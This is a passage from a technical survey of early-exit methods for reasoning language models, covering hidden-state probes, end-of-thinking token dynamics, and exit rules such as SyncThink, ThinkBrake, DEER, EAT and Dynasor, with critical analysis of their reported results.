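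$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot h_s)}, \qquad P(\text{option}) = \text{softmax}\Bigl(W \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr),$$

where softmax turns the four option scores into probabilities, as in the formula for choosing the next token. Boppana and colleagues trained one such probe per layer, on traces cut at random lengths so that it would work at any point.

On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe, which can read more than one token, correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 88% of the time, averaged over positions in the trace. A linear probe on a single token was right 32% of the time, close to the 28% or so expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues' linear probes worked because they always read the end of a chunk that contained an answer. An arbitrary token in the middle of a trace may not carry the information a probe needs, even if a token a few sentences earlier does.

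A powerful enough probe could compute the answer to the question itself. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels and found that it performed at chance. That check isn't very strong, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so any probe should fail. A later experiment on Qwen3-8B used a better check, testing whether the probe predicts the model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

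On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the trial answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Some layers contained information about the final answer while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods started low and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference of zero means the text and the hidden states became informative at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its hidden states on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions too.

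They call the reasoning on easy questions *performative* because it reads like deliberation even though the answer is already available inside the model. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was over 90% from the beginning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and the probe's reading didn't change.

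In another trace, the question was what a print statement would output in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the model turned to the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. A rule that stopped the model at 90% confidence would have returned the Python 2 answer.

The model also changed course less often in traces where the probe's confidence was high throughout. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. Those traces had 0.020 corrections, realisations or reconsiderations per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This doesn't conflict with Scalena and colleagues' count of words such as "wait" within a trace, because this comparison is between traces and uses a model to identify real changes of course.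 Individual changes did not reliably coincide with jumps in the probe's confidence.

Boppana and colleagues calculated how much an exit based on the probe would save, but their abstract and their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 give different figures.

| Figures from | Questions | Confidence needed to exit | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | MMLU-Redux | not stated | up to 80% | "similar" |
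| Abstract | GPQA-Diamond | not stated | up to 30% | "similar" |
| Detailed results | MMLU-Redux | 95% | 68% | 97% of the original |
| Detailed results | GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 50% | 97% of the original |

The detailed figures are safer to quote because they come with a threshold and the loss in accuracy. If a model scores 80% with its full trace, keeping 97% of that accuracy means scoring about 78%. The 80% threshold for GPQA-Diamond is also loose, and a stricter one would save less. In both cases the probe's prediction served as the answer, so the model never wrote one. That works when the answer is one of four letters, but a probe of this kind can't produce a number or a proof.

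### The name about to be written

A probe that recovers an option from the hidden states may be detecting the next word instead of the final answer. If a model is about to write "Option B would mean", its hidden state must already contain the information needed to write "B", even if the model then rejects B in the same sentence. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed a test to distinguish between upcoming words and final answers.

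The experiment used a synthetic puzzle with several named candidates. It examined the hidden state at the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, in cases where the right one had not yet been mentioned. It included only outputs that ended with the right answer, so the next name and the final answer always differed. Two probes of the same form were trained on these hidden states, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer. The table gives each probe's accuracy, with chance in brackets.

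| Model | Next name | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The probe could reliably read the final answer only just before it appeared. In Qwen3.5-4B, it recovered the answer 18% of the time 16 tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39% of the time four tokens before, and 86% of the time one token before. Two tokens after the mention, accuracy had fallen to 39%.

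A probe that was too weak to find the final answer would give the same result. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 32%, so the probe could detect a weak signal of that kind. The model might still encode its answer in a form that the probe can't read.

The result applies to a narrow setting. Thinking was off, so the models wrote their reasoning as part of an ordinary response. The puzzle takes several steps to solve, and a probe found no sign of the answer at the end of the prompt. At the tested positions, the models may not yet have reached an answer for a probe to find. The test does show that a probe can almost perfectly read a candidate that the model is not going to choose.

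With thinking on, the result was the opposite. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B MMLU questions and, like Boppana and colleagues, used an attention probe over the whole trace so far. Where the next option letter differed from the final one, the probe for the next letter beat a constant guess by 23 percentage points, while the probe for the final answer beat it by 63. Even before the trace had mentioned any option letter, the probe for the final answer beat the guess by 40 points.

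This experiment also tests whether the probe reads the model's answer or computes its own, which random labels could not test. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was following the model's answer.

The 63 points and the 23 points don't measure how much of each kind of information the hidden states hold, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next letter keeps changing, which by itself makes the letter harder to predict. The two experiments also differ in task, model, positions and type of probe, so it is unclear why they disagree. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running two models on both tasks, but their probes for the next name failed to train on the puzzle.

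The choice of model and probe also seems to matter. In another test, a probe limited to the latest 64 tokens predicted R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's final answer letter with 29% accuracy a quarter of the way through the trace, barely better than the 27% from always guessing the most common letter. That model is much smaller than the ones Boppana and colleagues studied, and the 64-token limit makes the probe weaker than theirs.

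### Decodable, decided and used

Information is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the hidden states on new questions. The model *uses* that information if changing it inside the network would change what the model does next. For the purpose of stopping, an answer is *decided* if further reasoning would not change it. The probe results are direct evidence only that information is decodable.

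An answer can be predictable before the model has decided on it. Anyone could predict that a model will answer 5 to "2 + 3" before it has computed anything, and a probe can likewise detect that a question makes one answer very likely. Even when a well-calibrated probe is 90% confident, the model will give a different answer about one time in ten, as it did on the Python question. A reliable prediction may be enough for deciding when to stop the trace, whatever the prediction is based on. But it doesn't show that the rest of the trace made no difference. Testing that requires continuing the trace repeatedly from the same point, or changing the hidden states.

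Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate, Han and colleagues replaced its hidden state at layer 20 with the one from just before it named a different candidate. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no replacement. They treat the experiment as exploratory. The rest of the trace was still in place, so the model had plenty of material to recover from.

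Probes can read information about correctness from hidden states, but it is harder to establish whether models use it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models carry this information but fail to exploit it, since they go on writing after the probe gives a confident prediction. Their replay shows that an outside rule could exploit it, but that rule was built from thousands of answers labelled right or wrong and only had to decide when to stop. Training barely rewards stopping, so a model could have the information and still keep writing. The probe might also be reading something that doesn't affect the model's later behavior.

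Nwadike and colleagues tested directly for an effect in a 3-million-parameter model they trained on a number puzzle. In one example, the model has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. If it starts with 10 × 50 = 500, it can finish with 500 − 75, but if it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it has to go back to reach that solution. Linear probes predicted whether an attempt would succeed, and their AUC rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace.

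The researchers then shifted the hidden states in the direction that the probes associated with success, which is called *steering*. If the model relied on that direction to solve puzzles, steering should have helped it solve more of them. In one setting, on 256 puzzles, steering corrected three wrong answers and made seven right ones wrong. Steering along directions found in two other ways corrected at most five answers and made three or four wrong, and no setting helped consistently.

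Larger models have given similar results. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), Yuan and colleagues could read correctness with probes in every model they tested, but steering two of the models did not consistently raise accuracy. Kirin also tried steering Ouro-RLTT and, on questions the probe marked as hard, giving it extra passes through its layers. Neither improved its answers.

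These failures count against the idea that pushing hidden states along a probe's direction makes the model reason better. They are weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, because the model may use it in a form that a simple push in one direction doesn't reproduce. Strengthening a signal that an attempt is going well also need not produce the right answer, since the signal doesn't contain that answer. The model could still use the signal to decide when to stop. The direct test would be to strengthen or weaken the signal and measure the probability of the end-of-thinking token.

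## What makes a model write the end-of-thinking token

Researchers can track the end-of-thinking token's score from the first sentence of a trace to the point where thinking stops. There is evidence that the score rises as the model settles on an answer, and also evidence that it stays low until some event in the text. A stopping rule based on this score could end the trace during the rise in the first case, but in the second it would have no signal to use before the event.

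### The token's rank

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SyncThink*, followed the token's *rank*, its place when all tokens in the vocabulary are sorted by score. They worked with distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and describe four phases:

- While the model restates the problem, the token drops below 10,000th place.
- While the model looks for an approach, the token recovers to about 1,000th place.
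- During calculation, checking and backtracking, it moves between about 100th and 1,000th place.
- As the model concludes, it climbs steadily to first place.

Li and colleagues then compared the end-of-thinking token's rank with accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Cutting traces off about 60% of the way through gave nearly the same accuracy as full traces, but the token's median rank at that point was still around 1,000th. They call this delay "cognitive lag". It is a problem for their method because the rank had hardly moved when the answers became good enough.

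Their exit rule therefore doesn't rely on rank alone. At token $t$ of the output, it stops the reasoning if the rank $R_t$ satisfies

$$R_t \le t\,e^{-\lambda H_t}, \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

with $\lambda = 0.8$ and an upper bound on how far the threshold can grow. The *entropy* $H_t$ is zero when one next token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. At token 500 with zero entropy, the threshold is 500, so the rule can fire with the end-of-thinking token in 500th place. With an entropy of 2, the threshold drops to 101. Both ranks are typical of the third phase, well before the final climb. And because the threshold grows with every token, the rule works partly as a length limit.

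Li and colleagues also give a reason to trust the end-of-thinking token in particular. They regard it as a bottleneck that condenses the reasoning, because when the model writes its answer, its deeper layers attend mostly to this token and very little to the reasoning itself. But this finding is about a token already in the text, so it doesn't show that a better rank before the token is written means the model has reasoned enough.

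The abstract reports 62.00% accuracy with 656 tokens, compared with 61.22% and 2,141 tokens for full reasoning. It mentions three models, but these figures come from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B alone. The token counts for the individual benchmarks average 671, slightly more than the abstract's 656.

| Benchmark | Full reasoning: accuracy, tokens | SyncThink: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6%, 440 | 87.5%, 383 |
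| MMLU | 61.2%, 1,676 | 59.1%, 643 |
| GPQA | 30.3%, 5,444 | 38.4%, 1,116 |
| BBH | 65.9%, 1,005 | 63.0%, 541 |

The whole gain in accuracy comes from 16 of the 198 GPQA questions. Full reasoning did unusually badly on GPQA. The model always took the most probable token and could write at most 8,192 tokens, so many of its traces probably hit that limit before finishing. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports 48.0% for the same model on GPQA-Diamond, with random sampling and twice as many tokens allowed for reasoning. The Llama model that Li and colleagues tested scored 24.2% with full reasoning, slightly below chance. SyncThink may have gained on GPQA mainly by ending traces that would otherwise have produced no answer.

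SyncThink's token savings are more convincing. With SyncThink, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B used less than half the tokens, and its average accuracy went from 75.9% to 75.5%. On the 7B model, SyncThink also did better than cutting each trace at a quarter of its length, which gave 54.9% accuracy with 827 tokens.

### Stopping at a near tie

ThinkBrake, the method of Song and colleagues, compares the end-of-thinking token with its strongest competitor. At the end of each sentence, let $y^*$ be the most probable next token other than the end-of-thinking token. The rule stops the reasoning when

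$$\log p(y^*) - \log p(\text{end}) \le \tau.$$

For most models they set $\tau = 0.1$, which allows the competitor to be at most 10.5% more probable, since $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$. Two invented cases show how this works:

| | $p(y^*)$ | $p(\text{end})$ | Difference | Log margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | stop |
| Case B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.51 | continue |

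In case B, the remaining 92% of the probability is spread over many other tokens, so no next token stands out. A rule based on the plain difference would treat the two cases alike. When Song and colleagues tried such a rule on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 35.0%, from 77.1% with full reasoning. With the log margin, accuracy was 67.2%.

Since $\log p(a) - \log p(b) = (z_a - z_b)/T$, ThinkBrake's rule has the same effect as adding $\tau T$ to the end-of-thinking token's score and stopping if that token then has the highest score. At a temperature of 0.6, this adds only 0.06, so ThinkBrake resolves near ties in favour of stopping. In case A, the model would have stopped 40% of the time without ThinkBrake.

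In at least half of ThinkBrake's exits on mathematics, the model was almost certain to stop thinking at that point anyway, so the saving must come from the other exits. The median entropy across all its mathematics exits was 0.018, whereas two equally probable tokens have an entropy of 0.69. An entropy of 0.018 means that one token had nearly all the probability, and the margin can only be below 0.1 if that token was the end-of-thinking token.

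ThinkBrake cut thinking tokens on mathematics and science questions by an average of 8% to 30%, depending on which of six models was tested. Average accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points for four of the models. It fell by 1.7 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and by 4.0 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which lost about 10 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AIME 2025.

Song and colleagues argue that these losses don't come from stopping too early. On AIME 2025, ThinkBrake stopped after 14,197 tokens on average, while the best stopping points, chosen with the answer key, averaged 11,618. They conclude that the model had often solved the problem and then gone wrong before ThinkBrake stopped it. But full reasoning was right more often than ThinkBrake, so some traces must have recovered after the point where ThinkBrake would have cut them. Stopping can be too early even after the first correct answer, as it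 would have been at 106 in the pie-chart trace.

### What sets off the jump

A causal study posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026 examined what raises the score of the end-of-thinking token, mainly in Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. It first measured how much each part of the network contributes to that score.

Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Every component adds an output $c_j$ to a running total, and the end-of-thinking token's score depends on how well the total lines up with that token's own vector $u$:

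$$z_{\text{end}} \approx \sum_j u \cdot c_j$$

When the model wrote the end-of-thinking token, the MLP in layer 27 of 28 supplied about 40% of its score. Eight components, mostly MLPs, supplied 71%, and attention supplied very little. Attention could still matter indirectly, because the late MLPs can only use information from earlier components.

The end-of-thinking token's score stayed far below that of the best alternative through most of the trace, even after the answer had stopped changing. It then jumped in a single step when the model wrote its final answer sentence, such as "So the final answer is 723."

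The author tested whether that sentence causes the jump by copying it into the middle of the trace and checking whether the end-of-thinking token became the most probable next token. The settling point here also requires a correct answer.

| Inserted sentence | Traces in which the model would stop |
|---|---|
| Its own final answer, after the settling point | 94% |
| Its own final answer, before the settling point | 16% |
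| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A random sentence with no answer | 0% |

Changing the number nearly removes the effect, so the wording alone isn't enough to produce it. The right number isn't enough either if it comes too early. The author concludes that the late MLPs form a "verification gate", which opens when a stated answer matches one the model has already computed internally.

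The experiment supports the idea that a match is needed, but the model might be comparing the sentence with text it has already written. After the settling point, a trace may well contain 723 as the result of a calculation, even if it hasn't yet called 723 the answer. Testing this would require traces in which the trial answer has settled but the number has not yet appeared in the text.

Two further experiments changed the network itself. In an *ablation*, the author disabled the four most important MLPs at the ends of sentences. The model could no longer stop, but it still reasoned coherently and its ability to predict text barely changed. In *patching*, the author copied the internal state from the real stopping point to the end of an earlier sentence, and the model then stopped in about 99% of cases.

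These results confirm that the late MLPs are necessary for stopping and that the copied state is sufficient, but they don't show where the check happens. Disabling the late MLPs, which write the token's score, would prevent a stop even if earlier layers had done the check, and a state copied from just before the token naturally leads to the token. The inserted sentences are better evidence about the cause, because they change only what the model reads.

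### Why steering fails in one study and works in another

Steering with a single direction did not trigger the stop at an ordinary sentence boundary, and the best direction had about 20% of the effect of patching. Steering worked better just after an answer statement, when the end-of-thinking token was already close to being the top-ranked token. Strong steering there could make the model stop even after a wrong number.

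Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found a direction in hidden states that affects when models stop reasoning. They took hidden states at the marker that opens the reasoning and subtracted the average for the easiest MATH problems from the average for each of the four harder levels. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction and grew longer with difficulty. A linear probe on the same hidden states predicted how long the reasoning would be, with a correlation above 0.8 for several models.

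Adding a small multiple of this direction lowered the end-of-thinking token's score and made traces longer. Subtracting it had the opposite effects, usually with some loss of accuracy. The effect on the end-of-thinking token was much larger than on randomly chosen tokens.

The LessWrong study tested whether steering could make the end-of-thinking token the most probable one at a given sentence boundary. Sheng and colleagues instead measured the length of the whole trace, which can change with a much smaller shift in the token's probability. If a model had a 0.2% chance of stopping after each sentence, it would write 500 sentences on average. Doubling the chance to 0.4% would cut the average to 250, although the token would still be very unlikely after any one sentence.

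The direction may also affect stopping indirectly. It came from differences in problem difficulty, so adding it might make the model treat a problem as harder and check its work more. Sheng and colleagues found that steering also changed the scores of words associated with reasoning. A model that checks less will state its answer sooner, and then stop for the usual reason.

### Does stating the answer always end the trace?

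The LessWrong author reports the same late-layer pattern in Qwen3-8B and in Magistral-Small-24B on MATH-500. These replications are the author's own, and all three models are small by current standards. The post says the answer settles "about halfway" through the trace for most problems the model solves, but elsewhere gives a median of around 30%. The two figures are compatible, since a median of 30% means that at least half the answers had settled before the midpoint, but it is unclear whether they describe the same traces.

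Lorup's data on Qwen3.5-9B offer an outside check on the main claim, that a matching answer statement triggers the stop. If so, little text should follow it. In 50% of traces on the hard set and 59% on the mixed set, the model stated its final answer before the end and never contradicted it. An average of 1,176 thinking tokens followed the statement across all traces, or about 2,100 per trace that had one.

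Qwen3.5-9B often states the answer it will finally give long before it stops reasoning. The answer has usually settled by then. Trial answers after the statement agreed with the final answer 95% of the time on the hard set and 98% on the mixed set.

This doesn't contradict the 94% result, because the LessWrong study inserted only sentences after which the model had stopped. Such sentences may differ from earlier statements of the same answer, for example by sounding more final. The studies also used different problems. GSM8K problems are fairly easy, and on harder ones a model may need to state and check its answer several times before it stops. A matching statement seems to be an important trigger, but it evidently doesn't always make larger models stop.

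### A gradual signal or a sudden jump?

SyncThink's phases suggest that the token moves toward first place over many sentences, while the causal study found almost no such movement. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose the best token has a score of 30, and the end-of-thinking token rises from a score of 10 in 10,000th place to 18 in 300th. At a temperature of 1, its probability is still only $e^{-12}$ times the best token's, or less than one in 100,000. The token's rank can therefore improve greatly while its score remains too far below the best token's for it to be likely to be chosen.

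Averaging the end-of-thinking token's score over many traces can also hide jumps. If the score jumps at a different point in each trace, the average will rise smoothly.

Some rank-based rules may be detecting answer statements. Wei and colleagues marked the point where a model first gives a definitive answer, and found that the end-of-thinking token's rank improves rapidly near that point. They trained a classifier to recognise the point from the token's rank at the current sentence and the five before it. The current sentence accounted for about 59% of the classifier's feature importance, as one would expect if most of the change happens at once.

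They derived a few simple stopping conditions from this. One stops the trace when the end-of-thinking token is among the top five candidates, and another when it has been among the top 20 for three sentences in a row. These rules can save tokens even if the signal is sudden, because the model often first states its answer well before the answer statement that ends the trace. ThinkBrake's exits also fit this account, since almost all of them occur where the token is already a leading candidate. SyncThink differs because its threshold is loose enough to be met without any jump.

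*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar jump in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The model stops when its current vector is close enough to the vector of the end-of-thinking token. In preliminary checks, the cosine similarity between the two was typically below 0.2 during the reasoning and rose sharply near the final answer. This model works quite differently from models that reason in words, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

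A direct test would measure rank and score margin in the same traces and mark every answer statement. If the rank predicts the stop before the first answer statement, and predicts it better than position in the trace alone, there is a real gradual signal. If the rank predicts the stop only from the first answer statement onward, it is mainly a low-compute way to detect that statement.

### Searching for shorter traces

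Huang and colleagues argue that reasoning models "implicitly know" when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides it. Their evidence comes from a search that compares whole paths instead of drawing one token at a time. Each path of $k$ tokens gets the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$\Phi(y_{\le k}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question. The search keeps $m$ unfinished paths and extends each by its $2m$ most probable next tokens, which gives $2m^2$ candidates. It keeps the $m$ candidates with the highest $\Phi$ and repeats. When a candidate ends in the end-of-thinking token, the search accepts that trace and the model writes its answer. With $m = 4$, each step compares 32 candidates and keeps four.

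Huang and colleagues tested this on 100 MATH-500 problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They also ran a version that ranks candidates only by the probability of their latest token.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Search by latest token | 79% | 2,129 |
| Search by latest token, stop only if the end token is among the top four | 89% | 2,609 |
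| Search by average log-probability | 92% | 2,609 |

For the search by average log-probability, the top-four requirement made almost no difference. Widening the search made responses shorter and more accurate, with diminishing returns. So the model's own probabilities help identify short traces that reach the right answer.

However, the gain in accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. Random sampling used a temperature of 1 and didn't exclude unlikely tokens, so a single unlikely token could derail a trace. In a later experiment on all 500 problems, Huang and colleagues report 91.6% accuracy for the same model without search, at 3,871 tokens. The problems and settings differ, but this suggests that the search mainly helps by shortening the response.

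When the end-of-thinking token first appeared among the candidates in this search, it consistently ranked first. On these paths, the model would therefore have stopped at the same point by taking the most probable token. The search had found a different path, on which the usual stop came sooner, so it is unclear whether the result shows that the model can detect when to stop. A slow climb in the token's probability would have brought it into the list near the bottom, so its arrival in first place fits better with the jump in the causal study.

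The average log-probability doesn't measure readiness to stop either. A path can score well because each step follows easily from the last, with few points where the model might turn to a new approach, and this is probably why such paths are shorter and more often correct. A model that has already taken a detour can't compare its trace with the ones it didn't write, and the experiment doesn't show that the detour alone could trigger a stop. As with the probes, an outside procedure can use information that the model itself may not use.

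The search also takes more computation than drawing a random sample, even though it returns a shorter response. That response has 2,609 tokens, of which 2,213 are reasoning. Because the search extends four paths at once, it computes about four times as many reasoning tokens, roughly 8,850. The answer brings the total to about 9,250, which is 2.7 times the 3,419 tokens of a random sample.

Huang and colleagues' more practical version, SAGE, extends paths by a whole reasoning step at a time. When it keeps two paths, it samples four possible next steps for each, so it generates about eight steps for every step in the final trace. It can generate these steps in parallel, which limits the delay but needs more memory. Huang and colleagues therefore also train models on the traces SAGE finds, so that the models can write shorter traces without a search.

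## Exit rules based on trial answers

A search such as SAGE extends several paths at once. Most exit rules instead follow the one trace the model is already writing, and interrupt it now and then to find out what the model would answer. They leave the model's weights alone and share a common loop:

1. Let the model reason until a checkpoint, such as a paragraph break, a fixed number of tokens or the word "Wait".
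2. Copy the trace, add a prompt for the final answer, and collect a trial answer.
3. Turn the trial answer into a score.
4. If the score passes a threshold, insert the end-of-thinking token and let the model write its response. Otherwise discard the trial answer and resume the trace from the checkpoint.

A check that doesn't stop the model uses computation but has no other effect. The rules differ mainly in the scores they use, and some replace the trial answer with something that is broader or takes less computation. Rules based on the end-of-thinking token's score, such as ThinkBrake, don't use a trial answer.

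### Confidence

DEER checks whenever the model writes "Wait" or a similar word. Software replaces that word with a prompt for a final answer. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens:

$$C = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i)\Bigr)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(a_i)\Bigr)$$

Suppose the trial answer is 109 and its three digits have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90. Their product is 0.873, and the score is the cube root of that, 0.956. With a threshold of 0.95, DEER stops the reasoning. If the last digit had a probability of 0.80 instead, the score would be 0.919 and the reasoning would continue.

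Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities keeps long answers from failing just because they are long, but it is less strict than applying the same threshold to the probability of the whole answer. A three-token answer can reach a mean of 0.95 when its whole probability is only $0.95^3 = 0.857$, and a six-token answer can reach it at 0.735. The first version of DEER used the arithmetic mean, which is even more lenient when one token has a low probability.

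Confidence in a trial answer helps predict how much the model would gain by continuing to reason. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) measured confidence before every "Wait" in 480 Nemotron traces on AIME 2024 and grouped these points by confidence, with about 1,700 in each group. The expected gain from further reasoning fell sharply as confidence rose, and was small once confidence was high. Because this gain is an average, it can be small even when further reasoning corrects some answers and spoils others.

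The rule works well in one example from Yang and colleagues. The problem defines $p = \sum 1/k^2$ and $q = \sum 1/k^3$ and asks for $\sum_j\sum_k 1/(j+k)^3$ in terms of them. The total $n = j + k$ occurs $n-1$ times, so the sum is $\sum (n-1)/n^3 = p - q$. DEER ended the reasoning at the first "Wait", and the model gave this answer using 1,037 tokens. Without DEER, the model expressed doubt about its result, tried other approaches, reached an apparent contradiction and gave the same answer after more than 5,000 tokens.

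In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report results for 11 models on 10 benchmarks. DEER shortened traces by an average of 19.1% to 80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%.

DEER's accuracy gains depend on the baseline. In the first version of the DEER paper, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 24.8% on GPQA-Diamond with full traces and 27.3% with DEER. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, measured 49.0% for the same model with full traces. The earlier baseline was therefore probably losing answers for a reason other than poor reasoning, such as traces reaching the token limit, and in that case exiting early can look like an improvement in reasoning. In Min and colleagues' tests, DEER saved 21.5% of the tokens and left this model's average accuracy almost unchanged, at 57.9% compared with 58.0% for full traces.

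Qwen3 models are often highly confident in wrong trial answers, so DEER also requires them to produce the end-of-thinking token right after the trial answer. When Xiang and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500, confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy, and the end-of-thinking token alone did better. The token condition is similar to the test in the LessWrong experiment, where a model was ready to stop after an inserted answer mainly when it had already settled on that answer.

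### Entropy

Writing out a trial answer may not be necessary. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, add the end-of-thinking token after each paragraph, usually followed by "Final answer:", and look only at the probabilities of the next token. Their signal, EAT, is $e_n$, the entropy of those probabilities after paragraph $n$, with the same formula as in SyncThink's rule. It tends to start high and then fall and level off at about the point where accuracy stops improving. To detect the levelling off, the rule keeps a moving mean $M$ and a moving variance $V$:

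$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha e_n, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha(e_n - M)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, these mostly reflect about the last five paragraphs. The reasoning ends when $V$, corrected for its starting value of zero, falls below a threshold.

So the rule stops the model once entropy stops changing, whatever its level. It would stop a model that stayed evenly divided between two options, with an entropy of 0.69, as well as one that was certain. EAT also can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token, which is why Scalena and colleagues discarded some of their traces. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes an alternative that averages the entropy over a whole trial answer and stops when the average is low, but this requires generating the answer.

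EAT's main advantage is that each check takes only about as much computation as generating one token. On MATH-500, EAT performed about as well as measuring confidence in a five-token trial answer, with a fifth of the computation. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, it used 12% to 22% fewer tokens without losing accuracy, but the main baseline was a fixed token budget rather than letting the model stop by itself.

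The entropy can come from a different, much smaller model. Wang and colleagues successfully used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to decide when to stop a Llama model with 70 billion. They also used a 4-billion-parameter model to stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose token probabilities they couldn't access, and saved at least a minute on each of three AIME questions. The signal therefore measures whether the text so far points a reader to one answer, and doesn't depend on information that only the reasoning model has.

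EAT works poorly on questions the model can't solve, because the entropy often never settles and the trace runs to the 10,000-token limit. For this reason, the reported GPQA-Diamond results include only questions that the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time. In ordinary use, nobody could filter out the other questions beforehand, so the savings would be smaller.

### Stability

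The oldest of these signals is repetition. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, interrupt the model every 64 tokens or so with the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and record what it answers. Their system, Dynasor, calculates how many of the last $w$ trial answers match the latest one:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

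If the last five answers are 112, 109, 109, 109 and 109, the score is 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would stop the trace here, while a threshold of 1 would require a fifth 109. Trial answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm" don't count.

Dynasor needs only the text of the trial answers, not their token probabilities. On competition mathematics it saved three distilled models 11% to 29% of their tokens at the same accuracy. The abstract's figure of up to 50% comes from three methods that generate several reasoning paths per question. One of them, self-consistency, returns the most common answer among the paths. Its stability score, called *Certaindex*, measures agreement between paths. If $n$ paths give answers in groups of size $n_i$, then

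$$\text{Certaindex} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log n}, \qquad H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\log\frac{n_i}{n}.$$

Certaindex is 1 when all eight paths give the same answer, 0 when all eight answers differ, and 0.73 when six paths give one answer and two give another. For the other two methods, it is the average or highest rating from a reward model, a separate model that rates the reasoning. Dynasor gives less computation to questions with high scores, leaving more for the rest.

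Fu and colleagues say that a stable answer may be wrong, because their rule is meant to predict the answer the full trace would give. They also sketch a proof that enough identical answers in a row will match the final answer, within a small tolerance. But the proof assumes that the model's distribution over next steps eventually stops changing, and that a long enough run of matching answers indicates that it has. Real traces can move away from an answer, and some of Brown and colleagues' traces moved away from a correct one.

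### Change over time

A confidence threshold can end a trace that is going well, but traces that never become confident keep running and use many tokens. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B worked on AIME problems, its correct traces averaged 12,000 tokens and its wrong ones more than 25,000. Confidence often fluctuated in the wrong traces but still rose on average, so a high value late in a trace was weaker evidence of a correct answer than a high value early on.

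Their rule, CoDE-Stop, therefore has two ways to exit. The first is an ordinary confidence threshold, which starts from 0.9 and reaches its maximum at the second checkpoint. The second adds up signs of trouble. With $c_i$ as the confidence at checkpoint $i$ and $T_i$ as its position in tokens, the *degeneration score* at checkpoint $k$ is

$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl(\log\frac{T_k}{T_i} + 1\Bigr)\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55\bigr].$$

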